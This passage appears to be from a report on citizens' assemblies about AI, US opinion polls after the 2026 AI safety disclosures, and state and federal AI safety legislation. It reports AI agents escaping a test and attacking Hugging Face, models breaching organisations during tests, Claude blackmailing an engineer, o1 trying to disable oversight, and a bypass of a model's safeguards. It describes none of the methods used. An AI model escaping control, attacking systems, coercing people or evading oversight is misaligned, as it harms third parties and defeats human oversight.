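### The missing question about losing control

As of early October 2026, no deliberative poll or randomly selected assembly appears to have asked the public directly whether companies should build superintelligent AI, or how much risk of losing control of it is acceptable. Most of the forums described here asked how people should use AI products. A person who wants AI agents to ask before spending money might support or oppose a ban on superintelligence.

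The Swiss assembly came closer to the subject. Before it met, a survey of 734 residents found that 63% were worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. In the preamble to its proposals, the assembly called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on AI's capacity to make decisions by itself, but it didn't explain in the proposals how a government should impose those limits.

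Project Save the World, a peace group, asked its "AI Risk Inquiry" whether someone needed to act now to stop AI from getting out of control. In the discussion printed in Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence*, one member replied that the problem was how people governed AI, not how they designed it. After five weeks the group agreed on a set of policies, listed in Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026). The first concerns the water and electricity that data centres use. The group was small and its published account doesn't mention random selection, so it is poor evidence of what the public would decide.

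Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies are best suited to questions about values and acceptable risk. Experts might estimate the chance that a system escapes human control, but they have no special authority to say how large a chance everyone else should accept. However, experts disagree enormously about the chance itself, so an assembly's answer could depend on which experts it hears.

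### Who attends

Random invitations don't produce a random sample, because most people decline. The Swiss organisers sent letters to 7,000 randomly chosen people. 734 completed the survey, and 177 (2.5% of those invited) were willing to give up four days. These volunteers were more likely than the other respondents to have a university education, and less likely to be on the political right.

The organisers partly corrected this by adjusting each volunteer's chance of selection when they drew the 40 members at random. People with a university education made up 44% of the survey respondents, 49% of the volunteers and 38% of the assembly. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) reports that at least 40 assemblies worldwide have used one algorithm for this kind of selection.

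The Swiss selection balanced age, sex, education and politics, but not attitudes to AI. Suppose half of a population is interested in AI, and that half is three times as likely to volunteer as the rest. Three quarters of the volunteers will then be interested in AI, and an assembly drawn from them could match the census perfectly and still have that imbalance.

The Stanford researchers compared attitudes before the forum and found that participants and the control group gave similar average ratings on all but two proposals. That is reassuring, though everyone in the control group had also agreed to take surveys about AI. An earlier forum with Meta, in 2023, involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) said that the results could be generalised to each country's population. That is a strong claim, since matching people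 on known characteristics can't rule out differences that nobody measured.

### Who writes the briefing

The organiser chooses the subject, the options and often the experts, so it can influence the result without saying anything false. Meta decides which topics suit its forums and develops the educational materials with Stanford and other outside experts. In the forum on wearables, an advisory committee checked the materials and supplied many of the experts. Participants could reject glasses that record without permission, but the proposals about glasses did not include keeping them off the market.

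The discussion platform can also matter. A fifth of participants agreed that it sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions, although 87% found the event valuable.

The Swiss assembly had a different conflict of interest. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, gave the opening presentation and spoke again on the second day. The assembly later asked for long-term research funding and named EPFL as a possible recipient. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. They may have been right, but people who rely on an expert to explain a subject can't easily notice what that expert leaves out.

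Asking people on opposing sides to check the materials is a better safeguard. The Program for Public Consultation (2024) gives survey respondents a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side. It had experts from both sides of the AI debate review the whole text, and made changes in response. An assembly on superintelligence could ask Yudkowsky and Andreessen to review the same briefing. If either objected to a passage, members could read the objection beside the passage.

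### Whether the views last

The reports on these AI forums don't include measurements of opinion months later. The best evidence on persistence comes from "America in One Room", a deliberative poll that brought more than 500 American voters together in 2019 to discuss five other issues, including immigration and health care. About a year later, they still differed from a control group in how they intended to vote and how they actually voted. A weekend's discussion can therefore have lasting effects on political behaviour, but we can't infer from this poll whether opinions on AI would survive a year of new products, job losses and break-ins.

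### What happened to the conclusions

Sponsors have adopted few of the public's conclusions. Meta says its forums inform its products and policies, and gives one concrete example: after a 2022 forum on harassment, it introduced a tool that automatically detects speech in its virtual worlds. Its summary of the forum on AI agents lists no decisions that changed as a result. The Behavioural Insights Team, which worked on Meta's first pilots, found that most participants wanted the company to use the process again, but only if it acted on their recommendations.

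Unlike Meta, Anthropic has used the public's answers to train a model. In 2023 it and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to vote on possible rules for an AI system and to suggest their own. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained an experimental model on it. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who designs citizens' assemblies, writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own rules.

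The project, called Collective Constitutional AI, was closer to an online vote than a deliberation, since participants did not meet or question experts. It showed that ordinary people's views can shape a model's behaviour directly, without a law. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. But Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote the much longer constitution of January 2026, with advice from outside experts and Claude itself and no public input. She also says that OpenAI's 2023 programme to develop ways of consulting the public, which she advised, fell far short of what the company's reach could support.

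Governments have made few promises either. In Colorado, people deliberated about a law while others were rewriting it. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on the state's law about AI in decisions such as hiring and housing, with 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. That same month, Governor Jared Polis formed a working group of industry, civil rights and privacy experts. It met in private and reached a unanimous agreement in March 2026, according to Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act*. The state has since replaced the law with a narrower one, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Even if legislators had studied the poll, they would have learned little about opinion in the state,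 because the margin of error for a sample of 52 is nearly 14 points.

Two earlier European panels also had little power. The UK People's Panel on AI consisted of 11 members of the public who followed events held alongside the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. They called for an international body to govern AI that would include citizens, but the summit had no duty to respond. In Belgium, 60 randomly selected people met over three weekends in early 2024, during the country's presidency of the EU's Council. Negotiators had already agreed on the main terms of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, so the panel came too late to shape them.

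More recently, about 150 randomly selected EU citizens gave the European Commission 23 recommendations after discussing democracy, social media and AI. According to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, the Commission said the proposals would "inform" its work. Open invitations to comment have been no more effective. *Lost in Translation* (2025) found that when Australia, Colombia and the United States asked for public comments on AI, policymakers were not listening or responding to people's concerns.

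Ireland is an example of a government taking an assembly seriously. A parliamentary committee there reviews an assembly's recommendations and reports to the government. In 2017 an assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. It could not make law, but politicians had to respond to its conclusions in public, and voters removed the ban in a referendum the next year.

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes giving citizens more direct power over the values of AI systems. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would choose three model constitutions, and a developer would have to train a model on one of them to win certain federal contracts. Council members would first spend three months studying AI, using materials compiled by experts in government and industry, so the companies whose models the council was judging could help write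 its briefing.

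## Did the disclosures of 2025 and 2026 make AI a political priority?

Governments can ignore a citizens' assembly more easily than an issue that decides elections. The second half of 2026 offers a rough natural experiment on whether disclosure can make AI such an issue. In July Americans learned that AI agents had escaped from a test and attacked another company, and in November they voted in midterm elections. The experiment is rough because the news spread nationwide, leaving no control group.

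Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and it acknowledged this the same month (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. On 26 August OpenAI and two research groups, METR and Redwood, published longer accounts of the Hugging Face attack.

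More disclosures and warnings followed in September. The Nightingale Collective published its report on the German wiki on the 4th, Dario Amodei called for slower development on the 12th, and OpenAI released its six incident reports on the 16th. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the company, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade. Late in the month, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

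Most American adults seem to have heard that AI companies wanted a slowdown. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Some of them may have exaggerated, but even if a quarter did, more than half of adults had heard.

### Opinion moved little

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported at the end of September that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A single figure can't show that the news had any effect, because just as many people might have said so in the spring.

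Questions asked repeatedly are more useful, and several show almost no change. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, "little changed" from March. Reuters/Ipsos found in October that 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk, roughly the same as in August 2025.

Another Reuters/Ipsos question seemed to show an effect. The share of adults who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the pollster first asked in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. With about 1,250 in each poll, the margin of error on the difference is

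1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,250 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,250) = 0.038, or roughly 4 points.

If opinion had not changed, two such polls would still differ by 3 points or more about one time in eight. The August poll also came after OpenAI had acknowledged the attack, so this comparison can test only whether the later news changed opinion.

There is better evidence that support for regulation rose. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026, six points more than in December 2025. If each poll had 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points, so the rise is probably real. But the polls were ten months apart, and worry about AI was already growing before the first one. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports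 that the share of voters who were very or extremely worried rose by 7 points in the two years to December 2025. If support for regulation had been rising at the same pace, about 3 of Navigator's 6 points would have come without the disclosures.

Opinion may have moved so little because most people already agreed with the warnings. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* describes a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, in which 72% of voters wanted AI development to slow down. In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The question mentioned biological weapons and loss of human control, which may have increased that lead, but even so there were few opponents left for a disclosure to persuade.

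The longest series of polls suggests that concern about AI rose most before 2025. Daily Kos' *Where do people fit into an AI future?* (2025) reports that 50% of Americans told Pew Research Center in 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about AI, up 13 points from 2021. Pew's figure had already reached 52% in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rise therefore came before the 2025 headlines about blackmail, and concern did not climb any higher that year.

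### More people called AI a priority

The importance people gave to AI changed more than their opinion of it. Navigator asks Americans to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. In December 2025, 7% picked AI, and the share rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. With 1,000 respondents in each poll, the margin of error on the change from August to October would be about 3 points, so sampling error can't explain the 10-point rise.

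This counts against the sceptics, who would expect a disclosure to hardly change AI's place among national problems. The timing suggests the events of September mattered more than the July disclosure. AI gained 4 points in the eight months that included the Hugging Face news, then 10 points in about two months. The July news may also have taken time to spread, and the longer accounts of the attack appeared only in late August. But candidates were campaigning hard in the same weeks, many of them against data centres, the large buildings of computers that run AI.

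The blackmail study of June 2025 had no comparable effect. AI was still a top-five issue for only 7% of people half a year later. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff, only 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues in the midterms.

In Navigator's October poll, AI was level with crime and taxes but still far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%).

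Other polls give very different figures for how much AI mattered to voters. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 44% of registered voters considered AI very important to their vote, which put it 11th of 16 issues. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their choice, and AI came last with 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In the exit poll, a survey of people who had just voted or had voted early, 23% called AI crucial to their vote and another 33% called it a major factor.

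| What the poll measured | Share |
|---|---|
| AI drove the person's vote (Mills, on Cygnal's poll) | 1% |
| AI is among the five issues Washington should focus on (Navigator Research) | 21% |
| The issue was crucial to the person's vote (exit poll) | 23% |
| AI is very important to the person's vote (Pew Research Center) | 44% |
| The issue was crucial or a major factor (exit poll) | 56% |

The differences come mostly from the form of the question. A voter can call ten issues very important but can name only one as the reason for a vote. The low figures are more useful to a politician who wants to know how many votes a stance on AI could lose.

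The high figures still matter, because people can want a government to act on an issue that did not decide their vote. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters named AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. But politicians can easily disappoint a majority of this kind, as the Senate did in its 2013 vote on gun background checks.

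### What the exit poll asked

News reports differ on what the exit-poll question covered. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026) describes the issue as "AI and data centers" and reports that it ranked last of five, well behind government corruption (90%) and the cost of living (89%). Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* gives the same 23% and 33% for data centres alone. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) calls the issue "AI data centers".

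These reports almost certainly describe the same question. The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections* explains that the firm SSRS ran the exit polls for a group of media organisations, so the television networks were using a shared survey. CBS's phrase "AI data centers" would explain the disagreement, since one reporter might shorten it to data centres and another might expand it to cover AI as well.

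If CBS is right, the 56% mostly reflects views about data centre buildings. A voter who worried about deceptive models but did not object to a nearby data centre would have had no good way to answer. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says a majority told exit pollsters data centres were a "top issue", but voters rated each issue separately, and this one got the lowest rating of the five.

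### The vote on data centres

Voters expressed their clearest views on data centres in direct votes. Local ballots on 3 November included 41 measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. Mills reports that voters passed 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. The one exception to this opposition was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and other developments. In Trenton, Ohio, 80% voted to ban data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts of power.

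Towns that hold such votes are not typical, because a measure usually reaches the ballot after a developer has proposed a site and its neighbours have organised. But national polls also show opposition. In the exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

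Much of this opposition predates the Hugging Face disclosure. In June 2026 Stuart Adams, the longest-serving president of Utah's state senate, lost a Republican primary after championing an enormous AI data centre near the Great Salt Lake. Residents feared that it would drain scarce water and strain the electricity grid. The attack by OpenAI's agents came a month later, so it could not have influenced the vote.

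The reasons people give for opposing data centres also have little to do with how AI behaves. In August 2026, survey researchers writing in The Conversation (2026) asked a representative sample of 1,000 adults about data centres, and 65% opposed building them in their communities. When the researchers asked people to explain this opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Another 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. One person in this last group wanted AI "proven safe" before companies used it on a massive scale, which is similar to the demand in the September warnings.

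The link to AI safety may be stronger than those answers suggest. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 57% of voters supported banning a local data centre when the alternative was one built without any AI-specific rules, and 38% did when the alternative came with required safeguards. The institute concludes that voters object to data centres without rules. But the safeguards covered openness and worker protection as well as extreme risks, so the poll can't show which of them reassured people.

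Secrecy seems to have made things worse for the industry. Alex Roark, who runs a technology policy group, told Broadband Breakfast that many data centres had arrived "behind non-disclosure agreements with zero community input". People in those towns may have turned against AI companies partly because the companies disclosed too little.

### Jobs, bills, party and use

Fear of losing jobs to AI is about as common as fear of losing control of it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in a late September poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways, while age and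 party made less difference.

But this fear was already common when few people thought of AI as a priority. In August 2025, 71% of Americans worried that AI would put too many people permanently out of work, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*. Job fears could still explain the later rise if more people came to see job loss from AI as a problem for government. The focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues ran in 2025 suggest that most people did not yet see it that way.

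Electricity prices are a more recent political issue. Chris Johnson, a Republican strategist, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres were not the most salient issue of the election but had become part of the argument about the cost of living. Concern about AI's effect on the environment also grew in the year to September 2026, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). A campaign about water and power could therefore have raised AI's priority even if no model had misbehaved.

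The election results probably owe more to party politics than to AI. On the eve of the vote, 48% of people who had voted or planned to vote saw their ballot as a vote against President Trump, and 25% saw it as a vote for him, according to *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026). Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology policy group, called attempts to describe the vote as an AI or data-centre election "wish-casting". In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott lost despite announcing a halt to new data-centre permits before the election, which gives Kovacevich's view some support, although Abbott's opponent said the halt existed in name only.

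Party may also have affected who cared about AI. In Pew's poll, AI was very important to 54% of voters who preferred Democratic candidates and 34% of those who preferred Republicans. Some Democrats may have adopted the issue from their candidates, much as Cohen's students adopted their party's view of welfare. But neither party had won the public's confidence on AI. Pointer reports that 23% of adults trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said there was little difference between the parties in areas that voted to restrict data centres.

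The spread of AI is a weaker explanation. In Navigator's October poll, frequent users were more hopeful than anxious about AI (40% to 26%), while people who rarely or never used it were far more anxious than hopeful (58% to 11%). This gap may exist because people who distrust AI avoid it. Fox News found that both use and worry had risen by the end of 2025, which would be surprising if using AI made people less worried. Even among frequent users, 62% wanted more regulation.

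The September warnings probably contributed to AI's rise as a priority, because they came just as the numbers jumped, whereas pressures from jobs, bills and the spread of AI had been building for a year or more. Persily also thought that executives' warnings had reinforced people's anxieties. When Navigator asked people for their two main concerns about AI, 44% chose safety and security, compared with 35% each for the economy and society, but the safety category combined scams and cyberattacks with threats to humanity. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% more about AI agents acting on their own, the subject of most of the disclosures.

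Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said the voters he heard from "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI". They felt that the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control. A report of escaped agents could easily add to that feeling, even among people who soon forgot which company was responsible.

The effect of the warnings is hardest to separate from that of the campaign, because both intensified in September. Researchers could compare places where candidates argued about data centres with places where they did not. If AI rose equally as a priority in both, the warnings would be the more likely cause. Researchers could also compare people interviewed in the days before and after OpenAI acknowledged the attack, using surveys that were already under way.

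### Outside the United States

Evidence from other countries could also help, since people there could read the same warnings outside an American election campaign. The most useful starting point is *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), which reports a survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. The survey took place in December 2025, seven months before the Hugging Face disclosure.

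Support for regulating AI was strong in all seven countries, highest in China, Britain and the United States and lowest in India and South Africa. Lundgren and Tallberg then showed people pairs of invented proposals and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than ones that put innovation first, about four times the gap for either of the other two features. The preference for safety appeared in every country, though in China it was small enough that it could be due to chance.

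People who considered AI risky were more supportive of regulation, and so were people who knew more about AI. Political ideology made no clear difference. The link with knowledge is encouraging for advocates of disclosure, but it may exist because people who already worry about AI read more about it.

This survey took place before the disclosures of 2026, so it can't show whether they changed anything. Lundgren and Tallberg expect views on AI to shift as people experience its effects. They compare AI with nuclear energy, where dramatic events have strongly affected what people want from regulation. If they asked the same questions again and found as large a rise in Britain and Germany as in the United States, that would suggest the American campaign was not the main cause.

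## Did disclosure change the law?

By early December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on the safety of the most advanced AI models, and Congress had passed none. All three states acted before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, so their laws can't have resulted from that disclosure. Earlier disclosures might have led to the state laws, and later ones, including Hugging Face's, could still lead to a federal law.

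### Whether governments follow opinion

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. They checked whether the government made each change within four years, and fitted an equation of roughly this form:

chance of adoption = *a* + *b* × support among average earners + *c* × support among affluent people + *d* × net support among interest groups.

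"Testing Theories of American Politics" estimated how strongly support from different groups predicted whether the US government adopted a policy change. With each group's support on a scale from 0 to 1, the coefficient was 0.76 for affluent citizens and 0.56 for interest groups. For average citizens it was only 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time.

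The main criticism of this study is that average earners and affluent people usually want the same policies, so it is hard to tell whose wishes the government followed. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of middle-income and rich Americans disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. The rich got their way on 53% of those and the middle class on 47%. That split is less alarming than the coefficient of 0.03, but it does not undermine the finding about interest groups, which is relevant here because AI developers and investors are well organised.

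One experiment is more hopeful. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about a spending proposal before the state legislature in 2008. They sent a random half of the lower house's 70 members the results for their own districts. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011) reports that these members were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wished. So some legislators do follow opinion once they know what it is. But this was a single vote on a subject the members had little other information about, whereas members of Congress have already seen many polls on AI.

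### How an event opens a window

The political scientist John Kingdon had an explanation for why laws sometimes follow events quickly. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers who worked on American health and transport policy. He found that specialists develop proposals for years while nobody in power pays attention. Then a disaster or an election makes a problem urgent, and people who have a proposal ready present it as the solution. Kingdon called this opportunity a policy window and thought it usually closes soon.

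If he is right, a disclosure can help pass a law without inspiring any of its contents. It can also easily get too much credit, because sponsors will cite the latest scandal to support a bill they had already written. To separate these possibilities, it helps to ask whether the disclosure came first, whether lawmakers cited it, and whether the bill was already moving.

| Measure | Disclosure that might explain it | Did backers cite it? | Already moving? | Position in December 2026 |
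|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | OpenAI's report on o1, September 2024 | Yes | Yes | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers' test results, 2024 and 2025 | Yes, through an expert report | Yes | Law |
| Senate vote to keep state AI laws | Claude's blackmail test, May 2025 | One House member did | Yes | Moratorium removed |
| New York's RAISE Act | Claude's blackmail test | Unclear | Yes | Law, effective January 2027 |
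| Illinois's SB 315 | Hugging Face attack, disclosed ten days too late | No | Yes | Law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Hugging Face attack | Yes | Yes | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Hugging Face attack | Unclear | Yes | Under revision |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Hugging Face attack | Yes | Unclear | Not law |
| Senators' disclosure bill | Warnings of September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Not law |

### The states

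California's first attempt to regulate catastrophic risks from AI failed even though a new disclosure seemed to support it. SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have made developers test their most expensive models for these risks and keep the ability to shut them down. On 12 September, after the legislature had passed the bill, OpenAI reported that its new o1 models posed a "medium" risk of helping people make biological and similar weapons, its highest rating for that danger so far. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said this made the bill more urgent. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models by cost and size instead of by how people used them. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it.

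Wiener tried again in January 2025 with SB 53, which at first mainly protected whistleblowers at AI companies. After the expert group Newsom had appointed published its final report in June, Wiener added the requirements on safety frameworks and incident reports. Newsom signed the bill in September. The experts had relied partly on results that developers had published, including o1's attempts to disable an oversight mechanism, so disclosure probably did influence this law, but through specialists. The blackmail headlines of May and June may also have helped. Compromise probably mattered more than either, because SB 53 left out much of what developers had disliked in SB 1047, and Anthropic endorsed the new bill.

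That summer Congress nearly stopped the states from passing such laws. In May 2025 the House approved a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. At a House hearing in June, Representative Neal Dunn brought up the test in which Claude blackmailed an engineer, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. His colleague Dusty Johnson suspected that day's testimony had "scared the hell out of" many committee members. Congress still seemed likely to pass the moratorium.

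The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose opposition was decisive, was mainly worried about children and musicians, and Republican governors such as Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas objected to losing their states' powers. Fewer senators opposed the idea than voted to remove it. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted for removal after a compromise collapsed. A disclosure about a deceptive model came before the vote, and at least one lawmaker mentioned it, but it probably had little influence.

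In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes objections from governors and lawmakers of both parties. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act within days of the order. State assembly member Alex Bores had introduced the bill that March, two months before the blackmail headlines. The headlines therefore can't have prompted the bill, though they might have helped it pass the legislature in June.

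The Illinois case shows the risk of inferring causes from dates. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the state's law on advanced models, on 6 July 2026, ten days before Hugging Face announced the attack. If he had signed the same bill three weeks later, many people would have credited the disclosure.

California enacted another law that September, which sets rules for how independent auditors evaluate AI products. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) describes it as the first state law of its kind. Newsom signed it on 9 September, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his warning about human extinction. The legislature was not responding to Coxon, because its deadline for passing bills was the end of August. The Hugging Face disclosure came early enough that it could have won the bill some votes.

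### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act is the strongest apparent example of a disclosure leading to a federal bill. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a company could pay up to $20 million a day for defying such an order. In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), published by Lieu's office, the sponsors present the bill as a response to the attack.

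However, the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the attack public. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes this, although its headline is wrong about when the sponsors introduced the bill.

The bill's contents also suggest that Lieu and Moran did not design it around the attack on Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered it.

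This is close to what Kingdon described, since Lieu and Moran had a proposal ready and the disclosure gave them a vivid reason to pass it. By 6 August, Lieu was citing further hacks by AI agents as a reason to pass the bill that year (Ted Lieu's office, *AI Kill Switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November.

Lieu's office also cited an earlier case in which officials acted quickly without a new law or much public pressure. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The department restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended the models for everyone.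 The department lifted the controls later that month. As advocates of disclosure to experts would expect, the finding had this effect because it reached an agency with the power to act. Lieu called the use of an export law for this purpose awkward, which is an argument for giving officials a better tool.

### Other responses in Washington

The FRONTIER Act even more clearly originated before the attack. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft on 4 June 2026 that already contained its main safety provisions. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that large developers would have to publish a safety plan, disclose the risks they had assessed before releasing a model, and hire licensed auditors every six months. Obernolte introduced these provisions as a separate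 bill on 23 July, the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. He argues in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that regulation must keep pace with the technology without undermining American innovation.

Later events may have changed the bill's contents. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November Trahan was working on a version that would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. In September, Dario Amodei had emphasised the danger of building models this way. But Trahan's party had also just won control of Congress, which made it easier for her to ask for more than Obernolte would accept.

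Other proposals appeared after the disclosures. On 9 September Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, citing the Hugging Face attack. It would ask a federal standards agency to write guidelines for tracking AI agents. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that on 24 September four senators, two from each party, put forward a bill that would require some AI companies to disclose more, with enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The timing is consistent with a response to that month's warnings, but work on the bill may have begun earlier. For example, Senator John Thune told Reuters in July that he had been working on a different AI safety bill "for quite a while", and he and Amy Klobuchar had introduced its first version in 2023.

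Lawmakers have found it much easier to investigate than to legislate, because a chairman can open an inquiry alone, while a law needs both chambers and usually the president. In September Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to the company for information, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. These inquiries pass the test better than any bill does, since they began after the disclosure and cited it.

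OpenAI's disclosure of its part in the attack did not start the FTC's investigation of AI companies. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the investigation had begun before the disclosure. An FTC official confirmed the investigation at the end of September 2026, in Reuters's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*.

The White House accord is probably a response to the September warnings. Trump signed it with the heads of six technology companies on 29 September, about two weeks after calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. The companies agreed to have internal and outside auditors assess safety. But the accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing", as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes. The government had also introduced a voluntary security review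 of advanced models in August. Public pressure seems to have led to commitments from the companies but not to a legal duty to keep them.

Congress had little time to do more before the election. The House returned on 14 September with four working days left before members went home to campaign, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Speaker Mike Johnson said that an emergency session to regulate AI would make the US lose the race to China. Democrats disagreed among themselves. Bernie Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligent AI, while others wanted stronger safety reviews or mandatory reporting.

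### Going to lawmakers directly

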